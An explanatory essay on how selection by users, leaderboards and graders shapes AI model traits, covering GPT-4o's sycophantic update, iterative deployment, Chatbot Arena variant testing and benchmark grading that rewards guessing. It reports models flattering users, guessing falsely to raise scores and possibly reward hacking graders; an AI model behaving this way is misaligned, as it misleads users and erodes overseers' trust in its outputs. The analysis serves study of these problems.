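A shopper who wants silicone does best to choose a pitch that claims the product contains it, even when most such claims are false. These choices reward false claims as well as true ones, so a model trained on the winning pitches will make the claim more often. In the Price equation, the covariance between making the claim and winning stays positive until every pitch makes the claim.

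The designer's instruction to be truthful may reduce false claims at the start, but it doesn't affect which message wins. Wei and colleagues' penalty worked better than their prompt because it changed the score. Shoppers could also penalize dishonest sellers by checking claims and buying elsewhere, but the shopper who checks does all the work, while later customers get most of the benefit.

Voters might like specific statements without caring about the false detail itself. A model with only a short biography to work from can be more specific by inventing a number, so specificity and invention would be correlated.

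Audiences can also adapt, unlike El and Zou's simulated shoppers. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in other people's behavior, the faster they change that behavior. If shoppers stopped believing any claim that a case is silicone, sellers would gain nothing by inventing the claim, and honest sellers of silicone cases would lose their advantage too.

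## GPT-4o and selection by user approval

While El and Zou simulated their customers, OpenAI used the approval of real people in April 2025, first to train an update of its chatbot ChatGPT and then to decide whether to release it. The updated model flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and kept it as ChatGPT's default model until August 7, 2025. Its history is well documented because OpenAI explained the mistake in some detail, journalists interviewed company employees, and researchers studied the users who later tried to stop OpenAI from retiring the model.

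### How user ratings entered the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes how the company makes such updates. Engineers start with a base model and fine-tune it on good answers written by people or existing models. They then train it with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score its answers. These signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

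The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 with users.

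| Share of the reward that comes from user ratings | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training favors the flattering answer once user ratings make up more than 40% of the reward. If two teams each propose a change that moves 25% of the reward to user ratings, a model tested with either change alone will still give the candid answer. A model trained with both changes will learn to flatter, because user ratings then make up 50% of the reward.

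### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through fixed sets of test questions, safety tests and hands-on sessions with expert testers. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. Results on the test questions were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. None of these tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release it based on the users' response.

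For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They found that the update had competed with many other versions of GPT-4o, which engineers had made with slightly different recipes. The engineers gave some users the handful of versions that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, which had become an important measure of success for the ChatGPT team.

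The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users too readily, in over-the-top language. Employees set up a chat channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI rolled out HH anyway on April 24 and 25.

Users complained right away. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

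In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its May post, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, rely more on hands-on testing, let some users try updates early, and announce even small changes. It said it would block a launch over bad behavior even when the A/B test looked good.

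### A training error or selection?

This can be read as an ordinary engineering mistake. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog note on OpenAI's post of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the post to a company's report after an outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". HH was already sycophantic when its training ended, before any user had compared it with the other candidates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022 that could have caught the problem. OpenAI reversed the release in less than a week.

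A training error explains why HH flattered people, but not why OpenAI chose HH over the other candidates. That choice met the conditions for selection, because OpenAI had several finished variants and gave heavy weight to users' preferences and habits in deciding which one to keep. If flattery made people return, the A/B test would tend to favor the most flattering candidate, whatever had caused the differences between them.

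Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether this happened, because neither the company nor the Times has published how sycophantic the losing candidates were. Without those figures, an analyst cannot calculate the covariance between flattery and success. HH may have won because it remembered more or gave better answers. Managers also heard objections and overruled them, so the decision did not rest on the numbers alone.

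The reversal was only partial. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those updates included GG. OpenAI accepted GG's flattery for a time because it did not want to lose the model's improvements over its predecessors in math, science and coding. The flattery and these improvements were correlated traits, although in this case the designers knew about the unwanted one.

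The explanation that it was an error therefore fits HH well, but fits GPT-4o as a whole less well. GG remained the default through the spring and most of the summer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to the hospital and three died. We cannot tell from these cases how many of the crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

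### How people rate flattering models

HH's success is weak evidence that users rewarded flattery itself, because the candidates differed in many other ways. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) isolated flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's reply had supported the writer. Participants read either a reply that supported them or one that agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The system prompt instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable,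 justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower participants' answers were, on seven-point scales, after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends | Quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
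| Imagined dispute, with a reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more, both as a capable adviser and as a moral one. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but did not significantly reduce the flattery's effect on their judgment.

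The sycophancy that made people want to return also made them worse at judging their own conduct, at least if the forum had judged them correctly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to remove it. They also expect that training on users' immediate satisfaction has already made models more sycophantic.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval but left out an important third option, a balanced reply, partly because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval. A chatbot that always finds fault is unappealing, and in the live chats it may also have been unfair, since the researchers had deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts. The results show that people prefer a model that takes their side to one that takes the other side, but a tactful and honest model might do as well as either. The experiments also measured whether participants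 said they would return, not whether they did. OpenAI's A/B test measured what users actually did, but it could not separate the effect of flattery from that of HH's other traits.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how common the trait was by giving 11 models from several companies 11,587 prompts and counting how often the models endorsed what the user had done. They left out replies that took no clear position. Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time on general requests for advice, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

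The GPT-4o in this test dated from November 2024, before the update that caused the scandal, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). One company's mistake in April 2025 cannot explain a tendency that was already common across the industry. The tendency could still have a shared cause other than selection, such as training on human ratings or on human writing in which people support their friends.

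### When each model learns from the last one's users

Users' ratings affect one model in a single update, but their effect can build up under iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a model, gathers data from its use, and uses those data to make or choose the next model. Users can influence later models this way even if the developer doesn't collect ratings. People post the answers they like on the web, paste working code into their projects and throw the rest away. When the developer later trains a new model on web pages, the training data include the earlier model's outputs that users chose to keep.

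Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, imitated this process with a small open model, Qwen3 4B, and three kinds of planning puzzles. In one, Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. The others involve pushing boxes around a warehouse and directing robots on Mars. Each kind had 1,000 tasks, and every generation went through the same steps:

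1. The current model tries to solve all the tasks.
2. A computer program checks the plans and discards those that fail. It stands in for users who share only what works.
3. The researchers add the successful answers to those from earlier generations. If a task has several, they keep the one with the shortest plan, and break ties by choosing the one with the least written reasoning.
4. They fine-tune the model on this collection, which produces the next generation.

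After five generations, the model solved about three times as many tasks in Blocksworld and the warehouse puzzle, and five times as many in the Mars puzzle. It also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, the original model's plans mostly had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. No person or stronger model had shown it how to do this. It had apparently learned enough from solutions to easy tasks to solve harder ones.

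Corrêa and colleagues also trained a series of models on all the answers, including the failures. This shows the effect of copying without selection, as did the neutral version of Pilgrim and colleagues' market. The table gives the average number of Blocksworld tasks that each generation solved.

| Generation | Trained on successful answers only | Trained on all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 52 |
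| 1 | 110 | 71 |
| 2 | 132 | 82 |
| 3 | 149 | 84 |
| 4 | 142 | 84 |
| 5 | 154 | 79 |

The models improved somewhat even when they learned from failures, perhaps because they picked up the format of the puzzles. That improvement accounts for about 27 of the 102 additional tasks that the fifth generation solved. Most of the gain came from selecting the answers, even though this left the fifth generation only 356 answers to learn from, compared with 4,017 in the other series.

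### A reward that nobody wrote down

Corrêa and colleagues proved that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning. In a simple version of that method, called REINFORCE, a model produces N outputs, each output gets a reward R, and training changes the weights by

change = sum of (R × g) / N

where g is the adjustment that would make that output more likely. Suppose R is 1 for outputs that people keep and 0 for those they discard. The discarded outputs then contribute nothing, and if people keep K of the N outputs, the formula becomes

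change = (K / N) × average of g over the kept outputs

Ordinary fine-tuning on the kept outputs changes the weights by that same average of g. The two methods therefore move the weights in the same direction, and the factor K / N affects only the size of the step. If people keep 52 of 1,000 outputs, the factor is 0.052. The formula also applies to outputs from earlier models, once it is corrected for a different model having written them.

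Any rule for keeping outputs therefore acts as a reward, even if nobody thinks of it as one. In the experiment the rule was explicit, and it rewarded plans that were correct and short. People who share a chatbot's answers follow no explicit rule, and may keep an answer because it is correct, funny, outrageous or kind to them. The next model would learn to produce more of whatever they kept, without its developer ever having seen the reward.

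Corrêa and colleagues worry that such a hidden reward could work against safety training. If the people or programs doing the choosing are biased, the bias might also accumulate over generations. The experiment supports the mechanism but did not test these concerns. A program checked every plan, the models only solved puzzles, and the researchers did not measure flattery or any harmful behavior. Real developers also filter their data and train each model in other ways afterward, which could cancel the effect or hide it.

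GPT-4o's update differed in that OpenAI deliberately added the thumbs-up signal to the reward, but the company misjudged which behavior would earn a thumbs-up. In both cases, the designers know that people approved of an output but not why they approved.

### Removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating, and OpenAI said one of its improvements over GPT-4o was that it reduced users' unhealthy emotional reliance. Many users wanted the old model back. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The campaign to bring back GPT-4o took its name from the hashtag #Keep4o.

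Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that within 24 hours OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) says only that OpenAI restored the model within days. GPT-4o came back as an option for paying customers, while GPT-5 remained the default.

Lai studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user called the model a partner in a creative business. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the campaigners cared about, not what ChatGPT users in general wanted.

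Even after GPT-4o became available again, OpenAI controlled when people could talk to it. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of 61,846 #Keep4o posts up to March 2026, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in late September 2025 that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. Wu also reports that in November, a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

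On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and this time it did not reverse the decision. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because most ChatGPT users do not pay and so could not choose it. Several hundred million people used ChatGPT daily, so 0.1% would still be several hundred thousand people.

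OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o more slowly elsewhere. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives April 3, 2026, as the end date for business and education customers who had built their own assistants on it. Developers could also use GPT-4o through the API, which connects other companies' programs to OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the version that followed ChatGPT's updates was due to be removed from the API on February 17. OpenAI plans to shut down the last two older versions on January 14, 2027.

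### Did attachment act as a selector?

In August 2025, users' attachment to GPT-4o affected which models OpenAI kept. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back because some subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth" and wanted more time to move their work to another model. Their protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning of a more general danger, that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. The model would not need to want or plan this. If people who feel understood protest loudly, and companies listen to protests, then models that make people feel understood will stay in service longer than others.

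However, users' attachment to GPT-4o did little to keep it available. Most people used whatever model OpenAI made the default, so GPT-4o's share of users collapsed once GPT-5 replaced it. The campaigners could not copy the model because only OpenAI had the weights, and OpenAI could decide when to switch it off. The company had much more freedom than the typewriter makers, who had to adopt QWERTY because typists would not learn another layout.

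Users' attachment to GPT-4o probably had a larger effect on its successors. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's fans "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got a friendlier personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to move in this direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A trait can thus outlast a model if designers build it into the next one because customers ask for it.

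This is selection only in a loose sense, because OpenAI chose to imitate the trait and could have refused. It is also unclear whether that trait was warmth or sycophancy, which often occur together. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a warm tone did not significantly change how right people thought they were or whether they would return, while agreement changed both. A company might therefore be able to offer a friendly model that still tells people when they are wrong. But participants in that experiment read a single reply, and someone who has talked to a chatbot every day for a year may value its tone much more.

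### Flattery in late 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested models for flattery between March and August 2025, and the two OpenAI models they included, GPT-4o and GPT-5, are both being retired. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 in its API on December 11, 2026. The results therefore don't measure how much the leading models of late 2026 flatter people. The rates may well have fallen, because developers have had more reason to test for flattery since the GPT-4o scandal and GPT-5 improved on its predecessor. They may also have risen again as companies made their models friendlier. Running the same 11,587 prompts on current models would be a cheap way to find out.

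Demand for GPT-4o has continued. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the campaign to save the model was trending on X again in October. OpenAI was about to shut down the earliest API version, from May 2024, on October 23. One campaigner proposed that the company publish the weights of models it no longer develops, but not their training data or methods. If OpenAI agreed, anyone with suitable hardware could run GPT-4o or build on it, and the company could no longer withdraw the model as it had withdrawn HH.

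## Leaderboards and the models built to score well on them

OpenAI compared its candidate updates privately, on its own customers, whereas public leaderboards rank models from rival companies and show the same scores to buyers, investors and competitors. A developer gains from a higher score whether its model has improved in general or only on the test. Universities have a similar problem when they judge scientists by how many papers they publish.

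### Laboratories that compete to publish

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Labs differ in effort, meaning how rigorous their methods are. A careful lab reports fewer effects that don't exist but also finishes fewer studies:

chance of starting a study in a round = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(effort)

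false positive rate = power / (1 + (1 − power) × effort)

Power is the chance that a lab detects a real effect. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round, one of the older labs closes. The simulation then draws ten labs at random and copies the one that has gained most from its publications. The copy's methods occasionally differ in small, random ways. No lab cheats or changes its own methods to get ahead.

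The table applies these formulas to labs with a power of 0.8 over 100 rounds.

| Effort | Studies | True findings published | False findings published | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes nearly nine times as many findings as the most careful one, so the simulation copies that lab's methods more often. Smaldino and McElreath started all labs at an effort of 75, held power constant and let effort evolve. Effort fell, and most published findings were soon false.

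The researchers then let labs repeat published studies, on terms that should have favored careful work. Journals accepted every replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly when the researchers fixed the share of replications at 25% or 50% of all studies. Even then, it eventually fell to its minimum.

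A simpler simulation, in which each lab's effort was fixed at either 75 (careful) or 15 (careless), showed why. With enough replication, careful labs did better on average, but the highest totals belonged to careless labs that were lucky enough that nobody exposed their false findings. Since the main model copies the best of ten labs, it often copies one of these. Replication might have protected careful work if the copying rule had depended less on the top lab.

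Smaldino and McElreath also looked for the effect in real research. They collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although statisticians had complained about it since 1962. These figures are only indirect evidence for the model, because the reviews did not measure effort, which is what declines in the model. A lab's power in the model also depends on its whole way of working, not just its statistical tests. Misunderstandings about statistics could also have kept power low in real studies. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that hiring committees look at more than the number of papers.

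### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. Users type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators, LMArena, choose scores that best fit the votes under this formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

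*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed records of about two million contests and found that companies could test many variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private variants and Google tested 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found no private variants from academic labs. Most of them worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

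Part of the advantage of private testing is luck. A score based on a limited number of votes depends partly on chance, and the highest of many scores is usually inflated by luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the gap between the two scores is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company that may publish the higher of two scores benefits from noise. The margins were about ±21 points. If they are 95% confidence intervals, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high.

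LMArena's estimate is lower, about 11 points for a company that tests 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and the gain disappears as new users vote. Singh and colleagues found much larger gains in a simulation, which LMArena criticizes because the result depends on how much they assumed the variants differed. The paper also reports these gains inconsistently, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The part of the advantage that comes from luck is probably modest and temporary.

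A company can also gain by finding a variant that voters really prefer, and that gain does not disappear with new votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, both finalists for release, which scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena considers it good that its leaderboard helps companies find their best models. This is true only to the extent that voters reward what the designers set out to build. ChatGPT's users may have rewarded something else in OpenAI's release test.

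### Training on the leaderboard's questions

Companies with models on Chatbot Arena receive many of the questions users ask there. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of the data. These questions help companies prepare models for the leaderboard because some come up again. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

LMArena disputes the small share that Singh and colleagues report for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and puts it at 40.9%. The two totals are close, though. Singh and colleagues report 29.7% for models with public weights and a separate 8.9% for fully open-source ones, which add up to 38.6%.

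To estimate how useful the data are, the team fine-tuned a model three times with different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the leaderboard, where GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
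|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge declined slightly or stayed about the same. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has fixed questions and no human voters, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point out that the two sets of rankings have a 98.6% correlation. But that figure comes from comparing models in general, and the correlation may be weaker for a model trained on this kind of question. The experiment shows that a developer can make a model better at leaderboard questions without making it better at everything, and gives little sign that the training damaged other abilities.

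### Llama 4

Meta ran its private tests shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. The company advertised that one of them, Maverick, had reached second place on Chatbot Arena. But the ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and it differed from the one developers could download. The experimental version tended to write long, chatty answers with many emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and that style and tone seemed to have helped the model's score. When LMArena added the downloadable version, that version ranked around 32nd.

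Voters had selected an experimental variant that most developers never used. The public could download and modify only the released version, so voters' preference for chatty answers had no direct effect on models derived from Llama 4. That preference could still affect later models if Meta built on the experimental variant or if rivals imitated its style. The immediate harm was to buyers who chose Maverick because of its rank.

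In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised several changes, including a "provisional" label on a model's score if the company tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label will stay until the released model has received 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a limit of perhaps three variants at a time and publication of every score. New votes can correct a lucky score, but they come from the same kind of users, so a model that won because of its style will keep winning.

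### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Some researchers propose tests with objectively correct answers as a safer way to select models, and such tests do avoid the problem of voters who like emojis. But the way a test counts errors can also reward an unwanted trait. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines how grading affects hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements.

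Hallucinations begin as a training error. A model cannot infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it must have learned the date. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Developers could then train it to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests discourage this.

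Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, and an admission of ignorance earns zero, so a model that wants the highest score should always guess. A grader can change this by choosing a level of confidence, t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then:

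p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. Suppose t is 0.75, so an error costs 3 points, and a model has a 60% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guess earns 0.6 points on average. With the penalty, it earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points, and the model does better to admit that it doesn't know. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.)

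Changing how errors are counted can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model abstains, while the other guesses and is right 20% of the time. The model that guesses then has 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | 60 | 36 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | 60 | −28 |

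When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing and knowledge both raise a model's score, so a buyer who wants a knowledgeable model and picks the one with 68 points gets the guesser. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers simply as right or wrong. The tenth gave some credit for admitting uncertainty, but might still score such an admission below a fairly good answer that contained hallucinations.

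The mathematics shows what earns the highest score, but developers could resist that incentive. Measuring how often their models guess is one way to find out how far they have followed it.

### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes such a measure with *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly. The cautious model in the example above would have a rate of 0%, and the guesser a rate of 100%.

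In October and November 2026, the rates of leading models differed widely.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |

Google kept its rates low while its models stayed near the top of the rankings, so competition does not force every developer to build a model that guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above Gemini 4 Carbon. A low rate doesn't require unusual ability either, since LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%.

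Developers have also been quick to reduce guessing. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% of the questions it did not get right. It still led the benchmark, mainly because it answered more questions correctly than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Google cut the rate by 38 percentage points in its next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI made a similar change in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis measured its rate at 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the older figures are not strictly comparable with those in the table.

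A model can have a high hallucination rate without guessing recklessly. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 questions and answers them all, it will get about 80 right and 20 wrong. Its hallucination rate will be 100%, even though every answer was worth giving under a penalty of 1. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest main score on the benchmark, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore get about 12% wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of about 57%, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra.

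Caution can also make a model less useful. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about things that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B made up an answer 7.3% of the time, and Google's Gemma 3 73.3%. But models that often declined these questions also tended to decline questions about real things. A developer who lowers the hallucination rate may lose users who prefer a good guess to no answer.

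### Whether graders have changed their scoring

Some graders now penalize errors. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists the factual benchmark among the main tests behind its Intelligence Index, the firm's overall ranking of models, so a developer that wants a high rank has some reason to discourage wild guesses. The firm also runs a test of legal work that gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

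The change is partial. On another test in the index, which has questions about long professional documents, a model gets credit only if its answer meets every criterion, so it would score no higher for admitting that it could not find one of the facts than for inventing it. A coding test that only checks whether a program works has the same effect.

The size of the penalty matters too. With a penalty of 1, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50%, which may suit a trivia quiz but not a question about a drug dose. If Artificial Analysis subtracted 3 points per error instead, Claude Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43. A model with only 50% right and 2% wrong would rank above it with 44. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude, which might guess less if the instructions stated the larger penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want graders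 to state the penalty in each question's instructions and to include it in established tests. They doubt that separate hallucination tests can do much while most popular benchmarks still reward guessing.

Graders can also keep some of their questions secret so developers cannot train on them. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and secret parts of its factual benchmark, the average scores differed by only 0.2 points. This suggests that developers had gained little from the public questions, at least on this test.

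Companies also publish their own figures, and have more freedom to choose what they measure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. The figure for its predecessor also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the models' performance. Artificial Analysis had measured 51% for Astra, but on difficult questions and counting only those that the model failed to answer correctly. A buyer therefore could not tell which model guesses more by comparing OpenAI's 2% with another company's result on the independent test.

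Training can make a model good at satisfying graders even if no leaderboard uses them. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, and the behavior could come from reward hacking during training as easily as from selection among finished models. OpenAI's Sam Altman acknowledged that the company had more work to do to make its new models "nice to work with".

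## Openly shared models and their modified copies

Meta could choose which version of Llama 4 to publish, but it couldn't control what other people did with it afterward. Anyone with the weights of an open model can change it and publish the result under a new name. Most people who do this use the website Hugging Face. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.7 million public models there in February 2026.

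People modify openly shared models by fine-tuning them or by training small add-ons called adapters. They also merge two or more models by combining their weights, for example by averaging them. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

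The original developer does not control which versions uploaders make, which ones users download, or which ones other developers build on.

### Family trees of 1.86 million models

People who upload a modified model can name its parent in a tag. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to reconstruct the family trees of 1.86 million models. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Five of its 18 direct children were fine-tuned and the rest were compressed. Only two of the fine-tuned models had descendants of their own. Some lineages ran to nearly 40 generations. The trees are incomplete because uploaders don't always name a parent.

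To measure family resemblance, the researchers compared metadata, the short record of a model's license, task, languages and other properties. They turned each record into a list of numbers, one for each term, with more weight on rare terms. The similarity of two models with lists u and v is then:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the records have no terms in common.

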